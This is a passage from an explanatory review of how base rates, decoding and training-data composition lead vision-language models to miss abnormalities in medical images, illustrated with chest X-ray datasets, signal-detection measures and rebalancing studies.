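The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

When the sum is above zero, "abnormal" is the more probable answer.

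In the earlier example of the 22-year-old's X-ray, suppose that a model gives a 10% prior to an abnormality when the request says nothing about the patient. The faint line near the edge of the left lung is three times as probable with a pneumothorax as without one. Adding the natural logarithms of the prior odds and this ratio gives −2.20 + 1.10 = −1.10, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, so the model answers "normal". If the request mentions the sharp chest pain and this raises the prior to 40%, the sum becomes −0.41 + 1.10 = 0.69, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and the model answers "abnormal".

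The table applies the same likelihood ratio of 3 to other priors. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio at which the two answers would be equally probable.

| Prior | Log prior odds | Log posterior odds | Posterior | More probable answer | Break-even likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.50 | 3% | Normal | 99 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 | 25% | Normal | 9 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0 | 50% | Neither | 3 |
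| 40% | −0.41 | 0.69 | 67% | Abnormal | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 75% | Abnormal | 1 |

Strong evidence overrides most priors. A large pneumothorax with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the 10% prior to 92%. But the likelihood ratio depends on the evidence the model extracts from the image, and a model with poor vision may extract little from a collapsed lung that any radiologist would notice. Its likelihood ratios then stay close to 1, so its answers stay close to its prior.

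A model's prior depends partly on how the request is worded, so the same arithmetic also covers invented findings. If a form that asks for a lesion's borders and shape raises the prior probability of a lesion to 80%, the odds of a lesion are 4 to 1 before the model considers the image. The model will then diagnose a lesion in a healthy tooth unless the X-ray is more than four times as probable without a lesion as with one.

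### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study people who must decide whether a faint signal is present, measures the two influences separately. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to VLMs that must say whether two photographs show the same animal. If H is the share of positive cases that get a "yes" and F is the share of negative cases that get one, then

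d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well the model separates the two classes. Psychologists call it sensitivity, but it differs from the share of abnormal cases the model flags. The second number, c, is the *criterion*, which is positive when the model leans toward "no" and negative when it leans toward "yes".

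On the wrist X-rays of Haupt and colleagues, GPT-4o had a sensitivity (d′) of −0.01 and a criterion (c) of −1.06, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a d′ of −0.03 and a c of 0.54. The two models therefore differed almost entirely in criterion. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a VLM grades the safety of damaged buildings, reports both d′ and c because a looser criterion alone can raise accuracy when many buildings are unsafe.

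Weak discrimination and a low prior together produce far more misses than either would alone. Assume, as the theory usually does, that a model's scores for normal and abnormal images form two bell curves of equal width. A model that always gives the more probable answer then has its criterion at

c = log[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prior probability of an abnormality. Because d′ is in the denominator, the criterion moves further toward "normal" as the evidence gets weaker.

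| d′ | Balanced accuracy with no bias | Abnormal cases flagged, prior 10% | Abnormal cases flagged, prior 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | Under 0.01% | 29% |
| 1 | 69% | 4% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 46% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% | 91% |

A model with a d′ of 1 extracts useful information from the image. If it followed Bayes' rule exactly with a 10% prior for abnormality, it would still call 96 of every 100 abnormal images normal. If 10% of the images were abnormal, its accuracy would be 90.1%, compared with 90% for a model that always answered "normal" regardless of the image.

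### How decoding hides a doubt

The user receives a written answer instead of the posterior probability. At a temperature of zero, the setting in the wrist and pneumothorax studies, a model always outputs its most probable token. Suppose it assigns "normal" a probability of 75% on each of 100 similar X-rays. If that probability is accurate, about 25 of the X-rays are abnormal, but the model answers "normal" for all 100.

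At higher temperatures, the model gives the less likely answer more often. If it assigned "normal" a probability of 75%, it would answer "abnormal" on about a quarter of its runs at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides the log-odds, so lowering it to 0.5 would double them and raise the probability of "normal" to 90%.

The effect is larger in a full report. Suppose a model rates each of twelve findings as 90% likely to be absent, and the findings are independent. The most probable report lists all twelve as absent. The chance that this report is entirely right is 0.9^12, or 28%, so it misses at least one finding in 72% of cases.

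Wording adds to the bias. There are a few standard ways to write that the lungs are clear, but many ways to describe an abnormality, because descriptions vary in side, size, position and degree of certainty. If a model assigns 40% to one stock sentence about clear lungs and divides the other 60% evenly among twenty descriptions of a pneumothorax, each description gets 3%. The stock sentence is then the most probable text, even though the model assigns a 60% probability to a pneumothorax. Token-by-token decoding doesn't always find the most probable text, but it can also produce the stock sentence when the pneumothorax descriptions differ in their first few words.

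Neural dialogue models of about 2015 and 2016 had this problem, answering all sorts of messages with "I don't know". A bland reply fits nearly every message, while a specific one fits only a few and can take many forms. One remedy was to choose the reply whose probability the message raised most, instead of the most probable reply. This discounts the prior and gives more weight to the evidence, so a reply that is likely after any message loses its advantage.

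### Where the confidence comes from

A model can be highly confident without any evidence from the image. The always-"normal" model described earlier could have learned its 90% confidence solely from training data in which 90% of cases were normal. It is perfectly calibrated in that population, but on a test set where half the cases are abnormal, it is only 50% accurate and therefore overconfident by 40 percentage points.

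Researchers often build test sets in which half the cases are abnormal so that they can measure both false positives and false negatives reliably. If a model has a large calibration error on such a set, it may be using a base rate that no longer applies, failing to use the image, or both. In Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax audit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average confidence of 97.6% would suit a population in which 2.4% of patients have a pneumothorax. If 2.4% were the model's prior probability of pneumothorax, image evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 41 to raise that probability to 50%.

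The base-rate account can explain high confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's token probabilities match any real frequency. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether language models use a stated base rate correctly, with text in place of images. Six open models and their post-trained versions, which had further training to turn them from text predictors into assistants, judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. A given change in the stated share of AI texts should shift the log-odds of an "AI" answer by a fixed amount, such as 1.79 for a change from 10% to 40%. The original models shifted by less than they should have, and most of the post-trained ones shifted by more. VLMs that people use as assistants have also had post-training, so a remark about how common a condition is could shift their answers further than it should.

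### When "normal" is the right answer

A base-rate answer is rational if the prior comes from the right population and both kinds of error are equally bad. Choosing the more probable answer then gives the fewest errors the available evidence allows. People often err by giving the base rate too little weight. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast screening in women over 40, where 1% have cancer and a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.80 / 0.10, or 8. Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, so only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Even physicians give far higher figures, often by quoting the test's sensitivity instead.

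But a screening service doesn't send those women home because 93% of them are healthy. It calls them back, since a second test costs much less than a missed cancer. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, set out the usual rule, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980. A doctor should act when the probability of disease exceeds

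p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm is what unnecessary treatment costs a healthy patient and benefit is what treatment gains a sick one. If the benefit of following up a true pneumothorax is nine times the harm of following up a false one, the threshold is 10%. The 25% in the worked example is well above that, so the X-ray calls for action although "normal" is three times as probable as "abnormal".

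A sparse query usually leaves out how much worse one error is than the other, and a model that outputs the likelier word in effect treats the two as equally bad. Stating the difference may not be enough to correct this. Liu and colleagues gave four language models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. They told the models how much worse one error was than the other, using three wordings and ratios from 20 to 1 in one direction to 20 to 1 in the other.

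Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations recovered the risk with an AUC of about 0.83, as good as conventional statistical models on the same data, so the models had the information they needed. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly to the costs. Usually, a bigger number in the prompt moved the answer in the same direction regardless of which error it made more costly. Not every model leaned toward "low" by default. With no costs stated, Llama-3.1-8B called 88% of the women who developed diabetes high-risk, and 51% of those who did not. The result is a warning about prompts that state costs, but it comes from text-only models and a single old dataset, and VLMs may differ.

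### Do VLMs add up evidence this way?

The most direct test of the additive rule comes from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four open VLMs 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage of text that supported another. In one, the photograph shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as grey. The researchers blurred the image in steps and replaced a growing share of the words in the passage at random. At each step they measured the log-odds between the two answers. They also measured these log-odds with the image alone, with the passage alone, and with only the question, which gave them each model's prior. They then fitted this rule:

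joint log-odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

They fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then tested the rule on new questions where both were. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule in which the model follows its more confident source did 22 to 35 percentage points worse. Adding a term for interaction between image and text barely improved the fit, although the two mix throughout the network. The weights also worked for other kinds of damage, such as blacked-out pixels.

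Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1. When Barua and colleagues let that weight vary in their fit, it stayed close to 1 in three of the four models. In Qwen3.5-4B it fell to between 0.53 and 0.66, so its prior counted for less than Bayes' rule requires. The fit also changes how to interpret some older findings. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave more weight to the image than to the text but could still follow the text, because a passage that states the answer directly is stronger evidence than a picture the model has to interpret.

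This experiment did not test abnormality detection. Its questions concerned invoices, street scenes and everyday photographs. The researchers also varied the evidence but never the prior on its own, so the experiment gives stronger support for adding the prior and the evidence together than for the claim that a base rate drives the answer. Laubrock did vary a stated base rate, but most models shifted their answers by the wrong amount.

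Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked at the prior from another side. Their five VLMs filled in a missing word in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". From the text alone a model may guess volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer while some men play volleyball. For each of 2,839 captions the researchers calculated the *linguistic prior*:

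P(text-only guess) / [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

They also had people judge the *cross-modal coverage*, which is the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions. A regression related both measures to whether the model's final word was correct. A stronger linguistic prior was associated with more errors in all five models, with coefficients from −1.6 to −3.7. Higher coverage was associated with fewer errors in four of them, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed almost no relation. These results fit the theory and are consistent with errors on sparse queries, since a caption with low coverage leaves more detail that the model must get from the image.

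Part of the first result follows from how the measure works. The formula gives exactly 0.5 when the text-only guess is correct and a higher value when it is wrong, so even a model that ignored the image completely would make more errors at higher values. Better evidence comes from captions where the model had already answered questions about the image correctly, including whether the women were playing volleyball. Accuracy on these captions was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the linguistic prior was 0.99 or above. The drop appeared in all five models, but it is small, and some groups had only about 50 captions. Fang and colleagues also found captions where a slight rewording, such as "in front of her" for "up to her", weakened the prior and changed the final word. They selected these pairs to show that this can happen, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often it does.

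A prior is easy to confuse with deference to text that the user supplies. A model that calls an abnormal X-ray normal may be following a false earlier report in the prompt, but that can't be the cause if the request was only "Describe this image". *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using items where the image, a hint in the text and the model's prior each lead to a different answer. For example, an image might show a drone with eight propellers while the hint gives the number as six and drones typically have four. An answer of eight means that the model used the image, six means that it followed the hint, and four suggests that it relied on its prior. Before counting an item, the researchers checked that the model could answer when all the sources agreed, and that it gave the typical answer when it had neither the image nor the hint.

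| Model | Followed the image | Followed the text | Gave the typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Across all eleven models, 18% to 52% of responses gave the typical answer and 2% to 40% followed the supplied text. Larger Qwen3-VL models followed the text much less often than the smallest one did, but their use of the typical answer fell more slowly with size. If this pattern holds for X-rays, larger models should be harder to mislead with a false report but still prone to answer "normal" without one.

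The design used by Lu and colleagues, however, probably overstates how much models rely on their prior. When the sources disagreed, the typical answer was always option A, and only the other two options were swapped. A was also the correct option in both preliminary checks. A model that tends to choose the first option would pass the checks and then appear to rely on its prior. The results also include a small example of how decoding hides the probability a model gives to answers it doesn't choose. Qwen3.8-27B chose the text's answer in 1.8% of cases but gave it an average probability of 5.9%.

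### Rare targets and human observers

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which a person looks for a target among other objects and reports whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%. They described this as the *low-prevalence effect*. Later experiments found it in searches for road hazards and in searches of airport baggage images, mammograms, and pictures of skin lesions.

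Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied this question in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which kept the share of cancers near 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the share of cancers was 50%, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be chance.

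If only the criterion had changed, d′ would have stayed the same. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so something else may have changed too, but the settings differed in many ways and there were few cases. Larger collections of data suggest that the criterion changes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved toward "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and d′ showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

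The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms an "absent" answer. A VLM gets similar feedback in training, where each predicted token is compared with the correct one, and if most of the reports are normal, the feedback repeatedly confirms "normal". It gets no feedback during use. A radiologist's criterion can shift with the cases of the past hour, but a VLM that handles each image separately keeps the prior set by its training and the request. A hospital therefore cannot lower such a model's threshold for reporting an abnormality by sending it more abnormal cases.

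Some human misses have causes that VLMs do not share. People who have pressed "absent" many times in a row sometimes press it again by reflex, and can correct themselves if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on searches with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, the human effect is less like the VLM one than the similar errors suggest. VLMs do make similar errors in visual search. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), which used computer-generated scenes of 20 to 50 objects, reports that simpler models often answer "false" by default, so they look accurate when the target is absent but miss targets in plain view.

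Evans and colleagues regard the human tendency as sensible in most of life, since a person who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is probably wrong. They doubt that it serves patients in screening, where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

### Predictions

If a prior sets the answer when image evidence is weak, naming a finding in the question should change the answers a model gives about the same image. People tend to ask about a pneumothorax when they suspect one, so the question is some evidence of one. Asking about it directly also means that a statement about pneumothorax no longer competes with every other sentence a description could contain. The direction of the change is less certain, because naming a finding could make "no" more likely if most questions about it in the model's training had the answer "no".

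A shift in the prior adds the same amount to the log-odds of every image, so true detections and false alarms should rise together, with d′ unchanged. If the name instead helps a model extract the relevant detail, detections should rise without a matching increase in false alarms. Sensitivity alone cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

A blank image has no bearing on whether the patient is ill, so its likelihood ratio should be 1 and the model's output should be its prior alone. Contextual calibration, one of the proposed remedies, subtracts a score obtained in this way. This measurement needs care because a blank image is unusual and may prompt a refusal. The scores can also depend on the exact form of the answer. Barua and colleagues found that Gemma3 would output "No" while giving almost no probability to lowercase "no", and they had to add an opening phrase before its scores made sense.

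The last prediction is that a model that answers "no" to everything should still score abnormal images higher than normal ones, perhaps 0.04 against 0.01, if a low prior is its only problem. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, so a lower decision threshold would separate the two groups. Testing this requires the probabilities behind the answers or the model's own ratings, because d′ is undefined when a model never says "yes".

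A pilot test by Laubrock, also on text, produced both possible results. Four commercial models judged chat messages that were mostly written by AI, and each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI with every prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, so it usually rated human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages. A prior moves every score by the same amount, so it cannot cause this reversed ranking, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

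## Audits of training data: how often the label or the report says normal

If a VLM has a low prior for abnormality, it probably acquired that prior in training. The public collections of chest X-rays let researchers count how often the training material says "normal", but the answer depends on what they count. Papers on report generation often confuse three base rates: the share of studies with no finding at all, the share of studies without one particular finding, and the share of report sentences that describe something normal. (A study is one examination, which may include several images.)

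A report on an abnormal study can still consist mostly of normal findings. *Learning Visual-Semantic Embeddings for Reporting Abnormal Findings on Chest X-rays* (Ni, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a report about a patient with suspected pneumonia. The study is abnormal, but the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is no. The findings section, where the radiologist describes the image in detail, has seven sentences. Five describe something normal, such as the size of the heart, one describes the suspicious patch, and one mentions surgical clips.

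### Counts from four public collections

Indiana University's IU X-ray dataset is small enough to label by hand. Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues went through all 3,955 reports and marked 2,314 (59%) as abnormal (*Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*).

For the larger collections, researchers wrote programs that search each report for the names of findings and for signs of negation or doubt. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) labelled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health this way. The researchers later extended the list from eight findings to fourteen, and the collection became ChestX-ray14. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labelled studies from Stanford Hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) labelled MIMIC-CXR, which covers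 emergency patients at a Boston hospital.

| Collection | Counted by | Total | No finding | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Most common abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-ray | Demner-Fushman and colleagues | 3,955 reports | 41% | 0.9% | 1.6% | Enlarged heart, 14% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Wang and colleagues | 112,120 images | 54% | 4.7% | 1.2% | Infiltration, 18% |
| CheXpert | Irvin and colleagues | 187,641 studies | 9% | 9.2% | 2.4% | Lung opacity, 49% |
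| MIMIC-CXR | Johnson and colleagues | 227,827 studies | 33% | 4.1% | 6.9% | Pleural effusion, 23% |

(The IU X-ray figures for single findings come from a subset of 2,435 reports that Wang and colleagues used to check their program.)

ChestX-ray14 is the only collection in which most studies have no finding, and the majority is slim. In CheXpert, 91% of patients' studies show or suggest something wrong. But individual findings are often uncommon. In every collection, fewer than a tenth of cases have a confirmed pneumothorax, and lung opacity is the only one of CheXpert's twelve abnormalities with more positive labels than negative ones (49.4% to 48.3%). Most patients can still have at least one finding, because many uncommon findings add up. If twelve independent findings each occurred in 15% of patients, only 14% would have none of them. If a model were trained on yes-or-no questions about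 each finding, most of the answers would therefore be "no", even if nearly all the patients were ill.

The label "normal" is less reliable than these percentages suggest. In the eight-finding version of their collection, Wang and colleagues counted 84,312 of 108,948 images as normal, or 77%. The fourteen-finding version has almost the same number of images but a much smaller normal share. The six new findings explain part of the drop, but the researchers also updated the labels, and the number of images labeled with infiltration rose from 10,317 to 19,871. Radiologists later curated part of this collection for a pneumonia-detection contest. According to *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays*, that part contains 6,012 X-rays with signs of pneumonia, while the program had found only 1,353 in the whole collection.

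The labelling programs also wrongly mark some reports as normal. A radiologist checked 687 MIMIC-CXR reports for Johnson and colleagues, and the program's "No Finding" label was correct for only 38% of the reports that had it. The sample was chosen to include a lot of disease, so the program would do better on ordinary reports.

### What the reports put into words

A report can leave a finding out or say that it is absent. CheXpert's table counts both as negative, but the text a language model learns from contains a denial only in the second case. Johnson and colleagues counted explicit denials separately.

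| Finding | Reports that say it is present | Reports that say it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 9,317 | 42,335 |
| Pneumonia | 15,769 | 24,205 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 53,188 | 27,072 |
| Fracture | 3,768 | 880 |
| Lung opacity | 50,916 | 2,868 |
| Atelectasis | 45,088 | 937 |

Four or five reports deny a pneumothorax for every one that affirms it, while 48 affirm atelectasis for every one that denies it. MedGemma-4B's errors in Kale and Bajwa's audit follow the same pattern, since it tended to miss pneumothorax and report atelectasis that wasn't there. Two findings in one model are weak evidence, and fractures fit the pattern less well. Reports affirm fractures four times as often as they deny them, but the models in Wang and Li's study usually left them out. Reports rarely mention fractures at all, whether to affirm or deny them.

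The table undercounts denials because, for 83% of the reports, the program read only the impression, a short summary at the end. It missed any "no pneumothorax" in the findings section.

Radiologists are more likely to rule out a condition explicitly when the indication, the stated reason for the X-ray, mentions it. In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared MIMIC-CXR reports with their indications. Among reports that did not affirm or suspect pneumothorax, 42.7% explicitly ruled it out when the indication mentioned it, against 9.1% when it did not. For fractures, the figures were 14.0% and 0.3%. Mentioning a condition in an indication is roughly like naming a target in a query, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to answer a query about a named finding with a sentence that begins with "no". It could equally learn to affirm the finding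 because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a condition mentioned in the indication is also more likely to be present.

The normal sentences are also far more repetitive. In *Addressing Data Bias Problems for Chest X-ray Image Report Generation*, Harzig, Chen and colleagues (2019) listed every distinct sentence in the IU X-ray reports. "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" appears 947 times, "the lungs are clear" 698 times and "no pneumothorax" 523 times. Of the 8,022 distinct sentences, 6,290 occur only once or twice, and descriptions of abnormalities, such as healed rib fractures, are often among them. This repetition gives stock sentences their advantage in decoding. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in MIMIC-CXR, where *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) found that 14,596 training reports, or 11.9%, had a findings section identical to another report's. The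 most frequent duplicates describe a normal chest.

Nguyen and colleagues counted more positive mentions than negative ones, 1.35 against 0.485 per training report, but their count probably understates how often reports describe normal findings. It counts labelled conditions rather than sentences, so "the lungs are clear" is not a negative mention of anything. Their averages also add up only if "No Finding" counts as a positive mention and reports with that label contain no negative mentions. Without "No Finding", the positive figure is about 0.93. The negative figure is probably too low, because radiologists are likely to rule things out in normal reports.

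Several papers mistake the large amount of normal text in reports for a large number of normal patients. *Diagnostic Captioning* (2021), a survey, states that most reports in both IU X-ray and MIMIC-CXR describe cases without disease. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Multi-Domain Knowledge Networks for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, write that normal reports greatly outnumber abnormal ones, and Harzig and colleagues write that most IU X-ray images are normal. The counts above contradict all three. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because adding more sick patients to a dataset also adds more sentences about their normal findings.

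### Early attempts to separate normal and abnormal text

The worry that report generators learn to write normal text predates VLMs. The generators of 2019 and 2020 were small recurrent networks whose scores are now only of historical interest, but two of the experiments still help explain the mechanism.

Harzig and colleagues built a report generator with two sentence-writing modules, one trained only on abnormal sentences and the other only on normal ones. Two annotators had labelled every training sentence by hand. Another part of the network planned each sentence's topic, predicted whether the sentence would describe an abnormality, and passed the topic to the matching module. On abnormal X-rays, the change raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with the radiologist's wording, from 8.8 to 9.8 in the simpler version of the model and from 9.1 to 9.7 in the other. These gains are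 small and concern only wording, and the paper does not report sensitivity.

The paper's more lasting result is that a model with a single writer got a higher BLEU-4 score when it produced the same paragraph for every X-ray in the validation set than it did later in training, when its reports varied. A researcher who kept the version with the best score would have selected a model that ignored the image. Researchers who choose which model to publish this way could therefore preserve or strengthen any default to normal that came from the data.

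Ni and colleagues selected 26,946 MIMIC-CXR studies for training, each with at least one abnormal finding. They trained two versions of the same generator, one on the complete reports and one on only the abnormal sentences, then checked which of fourteen labels each generated report supported.

| Model | Training text | Mean sensitivity | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic generator | Complete reports | 13.5% | 14.5% |
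| Generator with two writers, after Harzig and colleagues | Complete reports | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Basic generator | Abnormal sentences | 15.7% | 26.1% |
| Retrieval of existing sentences | Abnormal sentences | 22.4% | 31.7% |

(Precision is the share of reported findings that are really there.)

This design comes close to isolating the effect of the share of normal sentences, because every training study showed an abnormality. The generator trained on complete reports still wrote "no acute cardiopulmonary process" and "no evidence of pneumonia" for the patient with suspected pneumonia. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024) describes this subset as a remedy for the prevalence of normal studies, but leaving those studies out was evidently not enough to prevent such sentences.

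Leaving out the normal sentences raised sensitivity by only two points, and the generator still never reported a pneumothorax, a lung lesion or two other findings on the list. For the same patient, its whole output was two statements that the lung volumes were low. Replacing generation with retrieval produced the larger gain, but the model still found only 5% of the pneumothoraces.

Some later systems default to normal by design. In *Replace and Report* (2023), the model writes sentences only for abnormalities, and the system substitutes them into a template of a normal report. This improved clinical accuracy over earlier systems, but when the model misses an abnormality, the report keeps the template's sentence denying it, which no part of the system derived from the image.

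### Reweighting and adding text

In *SURE-Med*, Gu, Peng and colleagues (2025) kept the complete reports but added a training penalty for errors in sentences that report a definite or possible abnormality. They weighted the penalty by the rarest finding in the sentence, using 1 for findings with fewer than 8,000 training examples, 0.775 for those with 8,000 to 20,000, and 0.55 for those with more. By Johnson and colleagues' counts, fractures would get the full weight, pneumothorax the middle one and pleural effusion the lowest.

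On the MIMIC-CXR test set, this raised sensitivity from 42.5% to 51.6%, while precision fell from 54.0% to 52.7%. In a version of the system without its filter for outdated reports, sensitivity rose from 42.1% to 50.1% and precision fell from 52.3% to 50.6%. If these figures pool all the findings, the reweighted model reported about 24% more findings than before, and nearly half of the additional ones were correct. Findings added at random would have been correct much less often, since a given label applies to roughly one test report in ten. But a lower decision threshold could have produced the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at reading X-rays.

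Gu and colleagues also trained a version in which every finding got the maximum weight, so rare findings had no advantage. Compared with that version, weighting findings by rarity more than doubled the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and for uncommon conditions of the lining around the lung. For common findings such as an enlarged heart, the score barely changed or fell slightly. The balance among abnormalities therefore seems to matter, as well as the balance between abnormal and normal.

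In *SemEnrich*, the most recent rebalancing study, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) took the opposite approach and added normal sentences. They argue that radiologists describe abnormalities in detail but skip normal observations they consider uninformative. This fits the counts above, because a report in which five of seven sentences are normal can still leave out dozens of other normal findings. They grouped the sentences of a large collection by meaning and added normal sentences to each training report, leaving the test reports unchanged. The added sentences came only from groups that had appeared in real reports alongside everything already in the report being extended. For example, a report of a suspected mass near the right lung might gain a sentence about intact ribs.

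The F1 score for disease labels improved by 5.3% on average across five language models, which suggests that more normal text doesn't always make a model miss more disease. An explicit "no effusion" may give the model a contrast to learn from, whereas a report that doesn't mention effusion leaves it unclear whether the radiologist looked for one. But F1 can rise through precision alone, so the gain doesn't rule out a small loss of sensitivity.

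### The opposite skew

Published cases, teaching files and exam questions mostly show patients with something wrong, because healthy patients are less useful for teaching. A VLM trained on a lot of this material might expect disease in any medical image that comes with a question. That would fit the false alarms on brain scans and teeth. It would also explain how the same model can lean toward disease in some cases and toward normal in others. A request worded like an exam question would lead it to expect disease, while a request for a routine report would bring out the stock sentences.

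Testing this hypothesis would require training two copies of one model, one on teaching cases and the other on routine reports of the same kinds of disease, and counting their false alarms on normal images. The closest evidence is indirect. After training on abnormal sentences alone, the generator of Ni and colleagues had a sensitivity of 70% for pleural effusion but a precision of only 26%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it reported an effusion in about 36% of the test studies, although only about 13% had one. Training on abnormal text can thus coincide with frequent false alarms for a common finding. But the paper doesn't give the corresponding figures for the generator trained on complete reports, and training only on abnormal sentences is more extreme than training on any textbook.

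### From counts to causes

The models in the accuracy studies included GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, whose makers do not disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many chest X-ray reports the data included, or whether teaching cases outnumbered routine ones. The four public collections show only what such data tend to look like. Even a full inventory would leave questions open, since models fine-tuned from the same backbone can behave differently.

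Rare findings can also be harder to see. A fracture or a pneumothorax is rare in these collections and can appear as only a thin line, while an enlarged heart is common and large. A model that missed the rare findings because they were small would show the same correlation as one that had learned to expect "no". The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on ChestX-ray14 suggests that rarity alone need not prevent a model from recognising a finding. Its best AUC, 0.87, was for hernia, the rarest of the fourteen findings, with 227 examples. That figure is rough, because only about a fifth of those images were in the test set. Infiltration, the most common finding, with 19,871 examples, had one of the lowest AUCs, 0.66. AUC ignores the decision threshold, so a label's rarity could still make a model less likely to answer "yes" about a finding that it ranks well.

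The test set can make a model appear to lean further toward normal. Nguyen and colleagues found that "No Finding" applied to 41.3% of the MIMIC-CXR training set but only 19.8% of the standard test set, partly because the dataset's makers chose test patients to cover every finding. A model that had learned the training frequencies exactly would overestimate how many test studies are normal.

Rebalancing experiments are better evidence of a cause because they keep the images fixed and change only how the text counts. Their effects may not come from the balance alone, though, because removing normal sentences also shortens the reports, and Gu and colleagues increased the weight of abnormal sentences in general as well as that of rare ones. Gu and colleagues, like Ni and colleagues, tested their systems only on writing reports, so neither experiment shows whether a different balance in training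 would change a model's answer to a user's short question.

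## Prompt experiments in surveillance video and factory inspection

Changing a prompt takes much less work than retraining a model. Some of the most detailed tests that change only the prompt use surveillance video and photographs of factory parts.

### Adding a list of anomalies to a surveillance prompt

Yao and colleagues, whose results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came up earlier, used the test videos from two public datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. Both label every frame as normal or anomalous, and CHAD has the higher resolution. They cut the videos into clips of one, two or three seconds and counted a clip as anomalous if any frame in it was. The model had to answer 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal.

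The researchers wrote one prompt and used OpenAI and Google chatbots to produce twelve more (four short, four medium and four long), all intended to express the same question. Each of the thirteen also had a second version that added the dataset's list of anomalies, such as fighting.

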